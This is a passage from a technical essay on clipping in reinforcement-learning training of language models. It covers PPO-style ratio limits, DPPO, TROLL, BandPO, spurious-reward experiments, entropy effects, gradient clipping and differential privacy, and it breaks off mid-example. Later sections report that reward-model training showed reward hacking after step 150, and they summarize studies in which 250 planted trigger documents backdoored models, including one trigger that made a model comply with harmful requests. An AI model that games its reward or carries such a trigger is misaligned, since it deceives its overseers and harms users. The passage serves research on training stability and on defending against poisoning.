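Qi and colleagues object to the quantity itself. They compare two tokens in the same context.

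| Old probability | New probability | Ratio | Change in probability | PPO's clip, 0.8 to 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.0099 | Outside the band |
| 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.19 | Inside the band |

The rare token's ratio is far outside the band, even though its probability has barely changed in absolute terms. The common token's probability has fallen by 19 times as much, but its ratio is still inside the band. A language model chooses among more than 100,000 tokens, most of them very unlikely, so PPO often blocks changes that barely affect the policy while allowing others that affect it a lot.

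Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO) replaces ratio clipping with a rule that drops a token's gradient if the update would move the token's probability ratio further from 1 and the next-token distribution has already moved beyond a threshold. Comparing whole distributions takes too much memory, so the main version uses only the sampled token's probability under the old and new policies. It measures either the change in that probability or the KL divergence between the two policies when all other tokens are grouped into one outcome.

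Even in their own example, the result depends on the exact threshold. A limit of 0.15 on the change in probability blocks the common token, but the limit of 0.2 that they used in most of their large experiments lets it through. The KL version, with a limit of 0.05 nats, blocks it because the divergence is about 0.18 nats.

DPPO measures something different from PPO but enforces the limit in the same way. As Yao and colleagues note, the mask removes a gradient only once the policy is outside the limit. Qi and colleagues prove that their approximations can underestimate but never overestimate the true divergence. For example, if probability moves between "no" and "maybe" while "yes" stays the same, a sampled "yes" gives a measured change of zero, just as it gives PPO a ratio of 1. Another version tracks the 20 most likely tokens, which held 99.4% of the probability at the start of one run,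 but it performed about the same.

### What DPPO's experiments found

The clearest test used 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model could already solve some of the time, so a stable training method should get it to solve nearly all of them. DPPO did, but two methods with no limit on the policy collapsed, even at a learning rate of only 0.000001.

Developers usually generate answers with one piece of software and compute gradients with another, and small numerical differences give the same model slightly different probabilities in each. Many programs therefore recompute the old probabilities with the gradient software and use those as the baseline for the ratio. In the test by Qi and colleagues, a clipped method that did this collapsed, and so did DPPO when they switched it to the recomputed baseline. A limit measured from that baseline leaves out the difference between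 the two sets of probabilities, which grew during training.

They also looked for the smallest restriction that would keep training stable. Blocking updates on tokens in bad answers was enough, even when it applied only to tokens whose probability had already fallen by 0.5 or more. This blocked at most 0.5% of updates. Raising the threshold to 0.8 let training collapse again. They suggest that heavily punishing a token the model considers likely damages what it already knows. If so, most of the tokens that a normal clip blocks have little to do with stability.

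In five larger experiments, on models with 8 and 30 billion parameters, DPPO learned faster than GRPO and reached higher scores on two years of a competition mathematics exam. GRPO collapsed in one of the five, and MiniMax's method, which keeps every token's gradient and limits only its weight, collapsed in another.

### What happens without the clip

The probability ratio has two jobs in GRPO's gradient, which for one token is

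$$M_t \, A_t \, r_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta.$$

The ratio $r_t$ determines the mask $M_t$, which is 0 for a clipped token and 1 otherwise, and is also the weight that corrects for the age of the data. Zhang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Countdown, an arithmetic game, and tested removing the clip and the correction separately. With two updates per batch, removing the correction made almost no difference over 300 steps. Removing the clip made training unstable.

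The clip is therefore useful even though it does not enforce its band, but its usefulness depends on the rest of the method. Dr. GRPO, a variant that does not divide advantages by the group's standard deviation, reached a final reward of 0.74 with the clip and 0.73 without it. Zhang and colleagues attribute this small difference to Dr. GRPO's smaller updates, since the division inflates advantages when nearly all the answers in a group get the same score. Another method, which uses neither a ratio nor a clip, collapsed within 120 to 180 steps in both of their runs, but a strong enough KL penalty stabilized it.

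With one update per batch, the ratio stays at 1, so the clip never acts. Their GRPO run collapsed in this setting, with the reward falling to zero around step 900 despite a weak KL penalty (coefficient 0.001). Collapse is not inevitable, since the unclipped runs by Dwyer and colleagues did well on small models. The ratio would differ slightly from 1 if it used the generating software's probabilities, because of the numerical gap that Qi and colleagues studied.

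Zhang and colleagues' own method, Likelihood-Gated Policy Optimization (LGPO), has no ratio at all. It discards any answer to which the current model assigns a high average probability per token, above about 0.86. The reasoning starts from the smallest KL divergence that can result from changing an output's probability from $p$ to $p + \delta$, which for small $\delta$ is about

$$\frac{\delta^2}{2p(1-p)}.$$

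The same small change in an answer's probability $p$ produces about 25 times as much divergence at $p = 0.99$ as at $p = 0.5$, so it changes the policy most when the model is already sure of the answer.

LGPO stayed stable with one update per batch. With 16 updates per batch, it ended with a reward of 0.76, compared with 0.66 for GRPO. It discarded 24.7% of all tokens, but discarding the same share at random led to collapse within 100 steps, so it matters which answers are discarded. On mathematics benchmarks, its average scores were within about a point of GRPO's, and training was faster because it did not need to recompute old probabilities.

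Zhang and colleagues call this a soft trust region, but LGPO never measures how far the policy has moved. The formula gives the minimum divergence that a given change can cause, not an upper limit on the divergence from training, and the answers that LGPO keeps can move the policy by any amount. LGPO's success shows that training can be stable without a cap on change, though the experiments covered only models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on tasks with checkable answers.

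### Projecting onto a true KL limit

*TROLL*, the projection method by Becker and colleagues, comes closer to a real cap than any clip. It projects each token's distribution to keep it within a KL limit of about 0.05 nats. The gradient passes through the projection, so a token beyond the limit still contributes to learning.

The table gives success rates on 1,024 mathematics problems that Becker and colleagues held back from training. GSPO is a variant of GRPO that uses one ratio for the whole answer, and REINFORCE++ is also related to PPO.

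| Training method | Qwen3-8B, clip | Qwen3-8B, *TROLL* | Qwen2.5-7B, clip | Qwen2.5-7B, *TROLL* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 64.0% | 69.1% | 32.3% | 38.9% |
| Dr. GRPO | 65.3% | 67.4% | 33.1% | 38.9% |
| PPO | 60.2% | 71.5% | 32.4% | 35.3% |
| GSPO | 0.0% | 70.6% | 9.3% | 39.0% |
| REINFORCE++ | 62.6% | 72.8% | 32.3% | 38.0% |

Projection outperformed clipping in every comparison and prevented GSPO from diverging, as it had with its clip. The gains varied more on a separate set of mathematics benchmarks, where the larger model gained 8.3 points with PPO and 1.0 with GRPO, but lost slightly with Dr. GRPO. On programming tasks, Becker and colleagues report gains of 7 to 18 points over clipping with GRPO. The projection changed about as many tokens as the clip blocked, so its advantage does not come from restraining more tokens.

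The cap still does not constrain the network itself. The projection acts only on tokens where the network has already exceeded the limit, and a soft penalty with a fixed weight pulls the network back. When the next batch begins, the program uses the unprojected network as the old policy for that batch, so any remaining excess becomes part of the baseline.

To save memory, the program also compares only the sampled token and up to 64 of the most likely ones, usually 5 to 10. Becker and colleagues prove this adds less than 0.001 nats to the true divergence. Their proof assumes that the most likely tokens are the same under both policies and have the same total probability. An update that made a rare token common would violate that assumption.

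### Making the band depend on the token

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BandPO*, keep the clip but give each token its own band. They start from a limit on the divergence between the old and new distributions and ask how far one token's ratio could go without breaking it. The extreme case changes the token's probability and scales all the others by a common factor. For TRPO's direction of KL, the edges of the band for a token with old probability $p$ are therefore the two values of $r$ that solve

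$$p \log\frac{1}{r} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-rp} = \delta.$$

BandPO's band is looser than PPO's for rare tokens and tighter for common ones. In the three-word example, with $\delta$ at 0.05, BandPO's band would let the probability of "maybe" rise from 1% to 7.8%, while PPO's band would let it rise only to 1.2%. The probability of "yes" could fall from 90% to 78% under BandPO's band and to 72% under PPO's.

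The table gives average scores on three mathematics competitions. The wider band runs from 0.8 to 1.28, and the last column shows BandPO with its limit for common tokens loosened to match that band.

| Model size | GRPO | GRPO, wider band | BandPO | BandPO, loosened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 37.4% | 39.5% | 40.4% | 39.3% |
| 3 billion | 17.6% | 20.5% | 22.0% | 20.5% |
| 7 billion | 49.0% | 48.4% | 51.4% | 50.6% |
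| 8 billion | 44.1% | 46.6% | 47.4% | 47.2% |

BandPO did best at every size, though its lead over the better of the two fixed bands was only 0.8 to 2.4 points. Loosening the limit for common tokens made the results slightly worse each time, which supports Qi and colleagues' claim that PPO lets the probabilities of these tokens change too much. Part of BandPO's gain may come from keeping the model's outputs more varied.

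The formula Li and colleagues give does not strictly confine the ratio, although they write that their method does. They put the new bounds into PPO's objective, so a token whose ratio is out of bounds loses its gradient, as in standard PPO, and nothing pushes the ratio back. Keeping one sampled token's ratio within bounds would not enforce the original KL limit either, because probability could still shift among the other tokens.

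### What the newer limits would allow

The table shows how likely a single token could become in one context, measured from the policy that generated the batch, if training respected each limit perfectly.

| Limit | From one in a million | From 1% | From 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of at most 1.2, as in PPO | 0.00012% | 1.2% | 60% |
| KL of 0.05 nats, new policy first, as in *TROLL* | 0.64% | 5.5% | 66% |
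| KL of 0.05 nats, old policy first, as in BandPO | 4.9% | 7.8% | 65% |
| Change of at most 0.2, as in DPPO | 20% | 21% | 70% |

The limits are similar for a token that starts at 50% but differ enormously for a rare one. DPPO's limit would let a one-in-a-million token become 200,000 times as likely. The newer methods deliberately allow such increases so that useful rare tokens can grow, and this seems to work for learning mathematics. In theory, it makes them a weaker safeguard, because whether a model refuses or complies can depend on its first few words. In practice, the loss of protection is smaller than it looks from the table, because PPO's clip did not enforce the strict limit in the first row.

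### Stable training on a flawed reward

Nearly all these experiments score models on problems with checkable answers, and none of the papers measures harmful outputs. Stability still has some value for alignment, because a run that collapses can destroy safe behaviour along with the model's other abilities. If penalising likely tokens corrupts what a model knows, it might also corrupt its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Developers can see a collapse because the reward falls, but during reward hacking the reward keeps rising, so a method that makes training smoother and faster doesn't help them notice it.

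The most direct evidence comes from Qi and colleagues, who trained a 4-billion-parameter model on open-ended requests, using a learned reward model to score its answers. After 150 steps, DPPO was ahead of GRPO on both measures. Its reward was 51.3, compared with 36.7 for GRPO, and its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval was 80.9%, compared with 77.1% for GRPO and 59.4% for the model before training. By step 450, DPPO's reward had reached 70.3, but checkpoints after step 150 did worse on AlpacaEval. Qi and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking, and they reported the checkpoint from step 150.

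## How ratio clipping changes what is learned

PPO's clip does not hold a policy inside its band, but it does determine which tokens stop contributing to an update, and this affects which behaviours grow. For a token in a good answer, the gradient disappears once the probability ratio passes $1+\epsilon$. Multiplying by the old probability turns this into a limit on the gain:

$$\pi_{\text{new}} - \pi_{\text{old}} \le \epsilon\,\pi_{\text{old}}.$$

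With $\epsilon$ at 0.2, a token with an old probability of 0.5 can gain 0.1 before clipping removes its gradient, while a token at 0.001 can gain only 0.0002. The likelier token can gain 500 times as much, even if both come from equally good answers. Clipping never limits the increase for a token that starts above 0.833, because 1.2 times its probability is more than 1.

The difference adds up over a training run. If the limit held exactly, a token would need at least 35 batches to climb from 0.1% to 50%, but only four to climb from 50% to 90%. Supporters of caps want this delay for rare harmful outputs. But the limit equally delays rare good habits, such as admitting that a question has no known answer, although no developer intended this.

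The lower limit is also proportional, so a token with probability 0.5 can lose 0.1 and a token with probability 0.001 can lose 0.0002. To test whether the two limits cancel out, researchers have trained models on random rewards. These rewards contain nothing to learn, so any consistent change must come from the training method.

### Rewards by coin toss

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, with randomly assigned rewards. Its accuracy on MATH500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Lambert, one of the paper's authors, had earlier reported gains of 15.8 points from random rewards and 21.2 points from rewarding only wrong answers, in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*. The same methods often failed to improve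 Llama3 and OLMo2 models.

During training, the Qwen model increasingly wrote its reasoning as computer code, without running the code. The share of these answers rose from 65% to over 90%, and for this model they were more often correct than other answers. In slides also titled *Spurious Rewards* (2025), the researchers explain that GRPO subtracts the group's average score, so the expected advantage of any answer is zero when rewards are random. Code answers therefore receive as much punishment as reward, and the researchers reject the explanation that they spread because they were already common and collected more of the random rewards.

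They blame the clip instead. Outside the band, only gradients that pull a token back remain, so under random rewards the average gradient for a token is

$$\begin{cases} +\mu\,\nabla_\theta r_t & \text{if } r_t < 1-\epsilon \\ 0 & \text{if } 1-\epsilon \le r_t \le 1+\epsilon \\ -\mu\,\nabla_\theta r_t & \text{if } r_t > 1+\epsilon \end{cases}$$

where $\mu$ is a positive number that depends on the size of the advantages. A token at 0.5 has a band from 0.4 to 0.6, and the clip tends to pull it back from either side. A token at 0.85 would have to reach 1.02 before the downward pull began, so only the upward pull can ever act on it.

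This upward pull starts only when the token's probability has fallen below 0.68, so it restores lost probability and does not directly push it above 0.85. Over many batches, though, it could gradually raise the token's probability. Each batch takes the latest probabilities as its baseline, so a chance rise carries over, while the clip partly reverses a large chance fall.

Shao's team tested the explanation by removing the clip in several ways. Results became more erratic, with little or no improvement on average. Lambert took this as confirmation of the explanation.

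### Memorized benchmark answers

A month later, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, proposed that the model's training data had included the benchmark. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH500 problem. It completed the problem word for word 54.6% of the time and answered 53.6% of the truncated problems correctly. The rates for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer set of problems, Qwen's completion rate dropped to zero.

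They then generated random arithmetic problems that no model could have memorized, and trained on 700 problems of each length. Correct rewards steadily raised the Qwen model's score until it exceeded the model's best of 16 attempts before this training. Random rewards produced small, unstable gains on five-step problems, and these gains faded on ten-step problems.

Wu and colleagues disagree about the cause but accept much of the clipping explanation. They argue that clipping favours memorized answers because the model already assigns very high probability to their tokens. On this view, clipping brings out memorized answers instead of encouraging a style of reasoning.

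The arithmetic test doesn't fully separate these possibilities. The researchers estimate that a typical token in the ten-step problems had a probability of about 0.5, well below that of tokens in correct MATH500 answers, so random rewards may have failed because the model gave its answers lower probability, whether or not it had been trained on the problems before. They also report that the model's MATH500 answers overlapped more with its original answers after training on random rewards than after training on correct rewards (0.601 against 0.555, where 1 is complete overlap). But the gap was at least as large on ten-step arithmetic (0.251 against 0.193), so random rewards may just change the model less.

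The prompt's format complicates all these comparisons. Qwen's official chat format sharply lowered the untrained model's score, and Wu and colleagues found that much of the apparent gain from training only restored the score the model had without that format. In the *Spurious Rewards* slides, a prompt of meaningless placeholder text improved the MATH500 score by 19.4% without training.

### Gains without the clip

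Oertell, Zhan and colleagues questioned whether the gains were reliable. In their experiments on the same Qwen model, two algorithms that stay closer to the true gradient left performance flat under random rewards, while GRPO raised it with one random seed and lowered it with another. On a toy problem with two equally good choices, GRPO drifted towards whichever was more likely at the start, but the basic policy gradient did not. This supports part of Shao's explanation, but GRPO also divides advantages by the group's standard deviation, so the comparison does not isolate the clip's effect.

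In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) point out that Oertell and colleagues used a fifth of Shao's learning rate, half the batch size, different training problems and a limit of 1,024 tokens per answer. Chen, Li and colleagues kept Shao's settings for their own tests, except that the prompt asked the model to put its final answer in a box. The clip affected at most 0.2% of tokens in these tests.

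Chen and colleagues calculate from these settings that the unclipped part of the objective is at least 17 times as large as the correction from the upper clip. They conclude that the clip supplies no meaningful learning signal. This doesn't follow from the calculation alone, which compares average sizes and ignores direction. Under random rewards, the unclipped part is noise that averages out, but a small bias from the clip would accumulate if it always pointed the same way. A consistent bias one seventeenth the size of the noise would equal the accumulated noise after about 300 independent answers, and each batch contained 2,048. The bias may be far smaller than the bound allows, or may point in different directions for different tokens, but the calculation does not establish either.

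Their experiments are better evidence. Without the clip, the Qwen model often improved under random rewards, and with the clip it sometimes got worse. Tighter bands of 0.1 and 0.15 made little difference. Some runs failed, and the successful ones all reached about 70% on MATH500. This conflicts with the test in which Shao's team removed the clip. The runs that improved without the clip show that it is not necessary for these gains, although it could still contribute to them in other set-ups.

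Chen and colleagues also found gains outside the Qwen-Math models. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on a stronger model's answers improved about as much as Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Without the clip, its score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, then collapsed around step 150 when its gradients exploded. QwQ-32B improved on past problems from AIME, a competition mathematics exam, while the weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B showed no comparable gain on its easier training set.

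These results don't rule out contamination. QwQ comes from the same developer as Qwen. The paper also calls the Llama model's family uncontaminated in one place but describes the model's base and teacher models as contaminated on MATH500 in another.

Chen and colleagues try to explain why stronger models benefit by calculating how much advantage random rewards take away from correct answers. If $n$ of 16 answers are correct, the expected loss is $n(16-n)/16$, which is 4 for eight correct answers and 1.75 for either fourteen or two. The loss always equals the entire advantage that accurate rewards would have given. The calculation helps explain why strong models fluctuate less, but not why they improve.

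Several groups have seen Qwen-Math models improve on MATH500 under random rewards, but researchers still disagree about how much of the gain comes from clipping, from memorized problems, or from the model's existing strength. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, attributes the disagreement partly to differences in the prompts, models and clipping that the studies used. It also reports that most of the gain disappeared on the 2025 AIME, and that a benchmark older than the model can make any reward look useful.

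### Why the two limits affect entropy differently

There is much better agreement about the clip's effect on entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability:

$$H = -\sum_a \pi(a)\log\pi(a).$$

A model with low entropy gives nearly the same output every time. Chen and colleagues found that when they trained on random rewards, entropy fell with clipping and rose without it.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, studied each limit separately. Their explanation depends on the fact that language models usually give one token most of the probability. In a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, one token had at least 90% of the probability in 78% of contexts before training and in 92% after 360 steps. A probability that high cannot rise by a fifth and seldom falls by a fifth, so the clip mostly acts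 on rare tokens.

In the three-word example, the old policy's entropy is 0.358 nats. If training raised "maybe" from 1% to 5% and scaled the other words down to fit, entropy would rise to 0.488. Stopping at the clip's upper limit of 1.2% would prevent most of that increase, with entropy reaching only 0.366. If training instead lowered "maybe" to 0.2%, entropy would fall to 0.318, while stopping at the lower limit of 0.8% would keep it at 0.349. The lower limit therefore preserves variety, but its effect is smaller because a rare token can gain much more probability than it can lose.

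This would explain why the limits don't cancel. With both limits set at 0.2 and rewards assigned at random, Park and colleagues found that the upper limit had the stronger effect and entropy fell. It fell in Qwen, Llama and OLMo models, including those whose accuracy does not improve with random rewards. When they reset a model's weights, which made it give all tokens similar probabilities, entropy stayed roughly constant. Their explanation predicts this, since the model no longer had a dominant token.

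The proofs assume a separate adjustable score for every token in every context, which a real network doesn't have, so the paper also reports a test of one ordinary training step. Copies of the model shared the first update and differed only in the clipping used for the second. The upper limit lowered entropy by about 0.0015 nats, and the lower limit raised it by about 0.0006. Each effect had the same direction whether or not the other limit was on.

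They then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics with correct rewards, three times for each setting. The table averages results over four benchmarks.

| Clipping | Problems solved at least once in 32 attempts | Average accuracy per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Both limits at 0.2 | 53.5% | 38.0% |
| No lower limit | 50.2% | 35.6% |
| No upper limit | 58.5% | 38.2% |

Removing the upper limit barely changed average accuracy, but the model found at least one correct answer to more problems. The improvement was largest on the 2024 AIME, from 26.3% to 38.2%. On MATH500, the model with both limits did slightly better, though results varied widely between runs. In a further search over 15 pairs of limits on school-level word problems, models with higher entropy tended to solve more problems at least once, but entropy had no clear relationship with average accuracy.

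Lower entropy is not always harmful. Training with correct rewards also reduces it, because the model learns to abandon wrong approaches. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on hard AIME problems with random rewards, entropy fell with clipping and rose without it, but in both cases some runs improved and others declined.

### Changing the limits

The simplest fix is to raise the upper limit on the probability ratio and keep the lower one unchanged. *DAPO* (2025) introduced this change after entropy fell quickly in early runs and some groups of answers became nearly identical. It usually raises the limit from 1.2 to 1.28, which lets a token with probability 0.01 reach 0.0128 instead of 0.012, and a token with probability 0.5 reach 0.64 instead of 0.6.

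The higher limit raises the maximum gain by 40% for every token with room to grow, so the likelier of two such tokens keeps the same relative advantage. It still helps preserve variety, because rare tokens reach the limit far more often than common ones. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that the higher limit helped retain entropy over long training, and *Part I* (2025) found that it slowed the decline in models that had already had alignment training. *Part I* also warns that developers have little guidance on when to use the higher limit or where to set it.

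Raising the upper limit removes some protection against sudden increases in a token's probability, whether the token is useful or harmful. *DAPO* keeps the lower limit at 0.8 because loosening it could drive the probabilities of rare tokens to zero. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested loosening the lower limit in *BAPO* and found it worsened performance and made entropy fall faster, as Park's explanation predicts.

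CISPO, the MiniMax method that clips only the weight on a token's gradient, goes further by letting the probabilities of rare tokens keep growing outside the band. The weight is the same for positive and negative advantages, so updates from random rewards cancel out on average at every ratio, and the bias that Shao's team described disappears. With informative rewards, some bias remains, because a rare token whose ratio has risen quickly gets less than its full weight. However, CISPO never cuts off a token's gradient, which may be why it collapsed in one of the large runs by Qi and colleagues.

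Xi and colleagues instead adjust the limits during training. They found that tokens from bad answers dominated the updates, partly because the model wrote longer answers to difficult questions and often got them wrong. Before each update, their program starts with a band from 0.6 to 1.2. It raises the upper limit in steps of 0.05, up to 3, and the lower limit in steps of 0.02, up to 0.9, until tokens from good answers supply 40% of the training signal or the limits reach their maximums. Raising the upper limit admits more of the rare tokens from good answers, and raising the lower limit blocks more of the rare tokens from bad ones.

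On the 2025 AIME, a 32-billion-parameter model scored 78.1% before reinforcement learning, 78.8% after GRPO and 80.0% after BAPO. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the figures were 59.0%, 59.2% and 62.5%. The gains are modest, but BAPO also beat GRPO on the 2024 exam at both sizes, and a small Llama-based model improved from 58.4% to 66.0% on a broader mathematics test.

BAPO replaces a fixed limit, which an auditor could check, with an upper limit that varies with the mix of good and bad answers in each batch and can reach 3. When few answers earn a reward, BAPO allows larger updates toward the successful ones. This helps a model learn from a rare correct solution, but it could also speed up reward hacking if the first rewarded answers are hacks. Xi and colleagues tested BAPO only on mathematics problems, where this risk is lower.

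*Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) describes another approach, Clip-Cov, which targets the tokens that reduce entropy most, those with high covariance between probability and advantage. Clip-Cov randomly picks a few of these tokens and drops their gradients or applies a KL penalty to them. This avoids loosening the limit for every token, but loses some of the signal from answers that are both likely and good.

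### Detecting the bias

A developer who watches only the reward may miss these changes. When fair coin tosses decide the rewards, the average reward stays near 0.5 however much the model changes, so it would have looked flat while code answers became more common in the Qwen model. With correct rewards, the reward usually rises as entropy falls, so the run looks successful. Average accuracy can also hide the effect, as it did when Park's team removed the upper limit.

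Several measurements would make the bias easier to see:

- **Clipped tokens, by sign and probability.** The total share is too coarse, since it was below 0.2% in Chen's runs and says nothing about which tokens lost their gradients. If the upper limit mostly affects tokens from good answers that started below 1%, it is holding back rare behaviour.
- **Entropy over training, with each limit switched off in turn.** Correct rewards lower entropy by themselves, so a falling curve from one run cannot show how much the clip contributed. Short comparison runs from the same checkpoint can, although training without a clip may become unstable.
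- **The share of problems solved at least once in many attempts.** A fall in this number while average accuracy holds steady suggests that the model is losing alternative approaches.
- **A control run with random rewards.** The conference summary of *Spurious Rewards* recommends this, along with tests on several model families. It needs several random seeds, because single runs can move in either direction.

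Developers should also track how often specific habits appear in the control run, as Shao's team did with code. In alignment training, these habits might include refusing requests, flattering the user and admitting uncertainty. If a habit grows consistently under random rewards, the model did not learn it from the reward. A developer could then compare runs with and without the clip to see whether the clip is responsible.

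## Gradient clipping and the influence of single examples

PPO's clip lets the probability ratio leave its band, but gradient clipping does hold the gradient to its limit. The training program measures the gradient's length (its norm) and, if the length exceeds a threshold $c$, scales the gradient down:

$$\mathrm{clip}_c(g) = \min\left(1, \frac{c}{\lVert g\rVert}\right) g.$$

With a threshold of 1, a gradient of length 5 keeps its direction but shrinks to length 1, and a gradient of length 0.5 stays as it is. Plain gradient descent moves the parameters by the learning rate $\eta$ times the clipped gradient, so

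$$\lVert \theta_{t+1} - \theta_t \rVert = \eta\,\lVert \mathrm{clip}_c(g_t)\rVert \le \eta c.$$

With learning rate $\eta$ and clipping threshold $c$, clipping limits each step to a length of $\eta c$, so the parameters can move at most $T\eta c$ over $T$ steps. Koloskova, Hendrikx and Stich (2023), in *Revisiting Gradient Clipping*, point out that a model starting at a distance $R$ from the best parameters therefore needs at least $R/(\eta c)$ steps to reach them. If the program computes exact gradients, clipping only slows training, because it doesn't change their direction and it stops acting near a solution, where the gradients are shorter than $c$.

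### Why the bound fails for Adam

Developers usually train language models with Adam or a similar optimizer, which rescales gradients after clipping. Adam keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient, $m$, and of its square, $v$, and moves the parameter by about $\eta\,m/\sqrt{v}$. If clipping made every gradient a hundred times shorter, $m$ and $\sqrt{v}$ would both shrink a hundredfold, and the steps would stay the same. Each parameter can move by about $\eta$, so a step in a model with a billion parameters can be about 31,600 times $\eta$ long, whereas plain gradient descent with a clipping threshold $c$ of 1 would limit the step to $\eta$.

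Clipping still matters to Adam when one gradient is much larger than those before it. Suppose a parameter's gradient has long been 0.01 and one batch gives a gradient of 1. At Adam's usual settings, that step is 3.3 times the normal size. The spike then stays in $v$, Adam's running average of squared gradients, and a thousand steps later the parameter still moves at less than half its normal speed. Clipping the spike to 0.02 first would have made the step only 10% too large, with almost no after-effect. *U-Clip* (Elesedy and Hutter, 2023) recommends clipping before Adam for this reason. A developer who wants a true cap on the step has to clip Adam's output as well.

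### Clipping a batch and clipping an example

The usual practice is to average the gradients of all the examples in a batch and clip the average. *Weak-$L^\alpha$ Noise, Strong Guarantees* (Nekrasova, Sidorov and colleagues, 2026) traces this practice from recurrent networks in 2013 to GPT-3 and LLaMA. Clipping the average guards against spikes, but it does not stop one example from controlling the step.

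Suppose nine examples in a batch of ten each have a gradient of 1 and the tenth has a gradient of −100. The average is −9.1. Clipping the average to a maximum size of 1 gives −1, so the step still goes in the direction that reduces the loss on the tenth example. If each example's gradient is clipped before averaging, the tenth contributes −1 and the average is 0.8, so the step goes in the direction that reduces the loss on the other nine.

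Per-example clipping is slow because it requires computing a separate gradient for every example. In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) trained an image classifier with ordinary training and with a differentially private method that clips each example's gradient. Thirty passes through the data took 8 hours with ordinary training, while a single pass took 3.5 hours with the private method.

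### Differential privacy

That method aims at differential privacy, which requires that adding or removing any one example makes little difference to what training produces. In the definition given by Zhang, Bu and colleagues (2023), in *Differentially Private SGD without Clipping Bias*, a training procedure $M$ is private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one example, and any set $S$ of possible results,

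$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\epsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

Smaller values of $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ mean stronger privacy. The standard algorithm, DP-SGD, clips each example's gradient at $c$, sums the results and adds Gaussian noise. Because of the clipping, adding or removing one example changes the sum by at most $c$, which is called the sensitivity bound. The noise has to be large enough to hide a change of that size. For a single release of such a sum with $\epsilon$ at 0.5 and $\delta$ at one in a million, the usual formula, $c\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}/\epsilon$, gives noise with a standard deviation of $10.6c$ in every direction. Training runs use much less noise per step, partly because a random batch leaves out most of the examples and partly because developers accept a larger $\epsilon$.

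Clipping without noise gives no such guarantee. If the program makes the same random choices each time, the same data always produce the same model. Suppose removing one example changes this model slightly, and let $S$ contain only the original model. The probability that training produces a model in $S$ is 1 with the example and 0 without it, so the inequality fails for any $\delta$ below 1. The change may also grow during training, because a small difference in an early step alters every later gradient. Noise makes the possible results of the two runs overlap at each step, and adding up the privacy losses from all the steps gives a limit on the loss for the whole run.

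If $\delta$ is zero, the definition is a ratio cap on trained models, since one example can't make any result more than $e^{\epsilon}$ times as likely. The argument that a ratio cap also caps harm therefore applies, and the trusted reference is training without that example.

### Poisoned data

An attacker can plant more than one example in the training data, and the guarantee weakens exponentially as the number grows, as *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025) also notes. For $k$ examples, the factor is $e^{k\epsilon}$. One of Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's models had an $\epsilon$ of 6.23 and a $\delta$ of one in a million. Suppose that clean data would lead to some harmful result with a probability of one in a million. One poisoned example could raise that to at most 0.05%, and two could raise it to at most 26%. With three,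 the bound exceeds 100%, so the theorem no longer guarantees any protection, though the real protection may be better than this worst case.

Real attacks need more than three examples, but a few hundred can be enough. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They planted documents in which a trigger phrase came before gibberish. A hundred of these documents were not enough, but 250 taught models of every size to produce gibberish after the trigger, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger,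 and again the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data.

Another of their experiments suggests why capping each step may do little against such attacks. When they put more poisoned examples in each batch, the attack needed more of them in total. They suggest that a model must take a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data to learn the behaviour. If so, the attack depends on many updates of ordinary size, and clipping limits the size of updates but not their number. A privacy guarantee could cover all 250 documents together, but limiting their joint effect to a factor of ten would require an $\epsilon$ of about 0.009. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov aimed for an $\epsilon$ below 10.

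*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) studied a subtler attack, in which an attacker plants posts in public discussions to make a model prefer one entity over another. A clean model with 65 million parameters preferred the attacker's choice 55.3% of the time.

| Poison as a share of training text | Preference for the attacker's choice | Increase | Increase after fine-tuning |
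|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 58.3% | 3.0 points | 1.8 points |
| 0.01% | 64.8% | 9.5 points | 5.5 points |
| 0.1% | 73.9% | 18.6 points | 7.4 points |

A hundred times as much poison had only about six times the effect, so the first posts did the most damage per post. After fine-tuning on instructions, less than 15% of the effect remained in larger models, compared with about 40% in the smallest. Posts like these resemble ordinary discussion, so their gradients are probably of ordinary length, and a clip set to catch outliers would not shrink them. Both studies are about attacks, and how much a tight per-example clip would have helped remains an open question.

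### Ten data points

A small example shows how per-example clipping changes the result of training. Suppose the model is a single number $\theta$, which should estimate the mean of ten data points. Nine are at 0 and one is at 10, so the mean is 1. With a loss of $\tfrac12(\theta - x)^2$ for a point $x$, the gradient is $\theta - x$.

If the program clips each gradient at 1, the point at 10 contributes −1 as long as $\theta$ is below 9. Each of the others contributes $\theta$ as long as $\theta$ is below 1. Training stops moving when these cancel:

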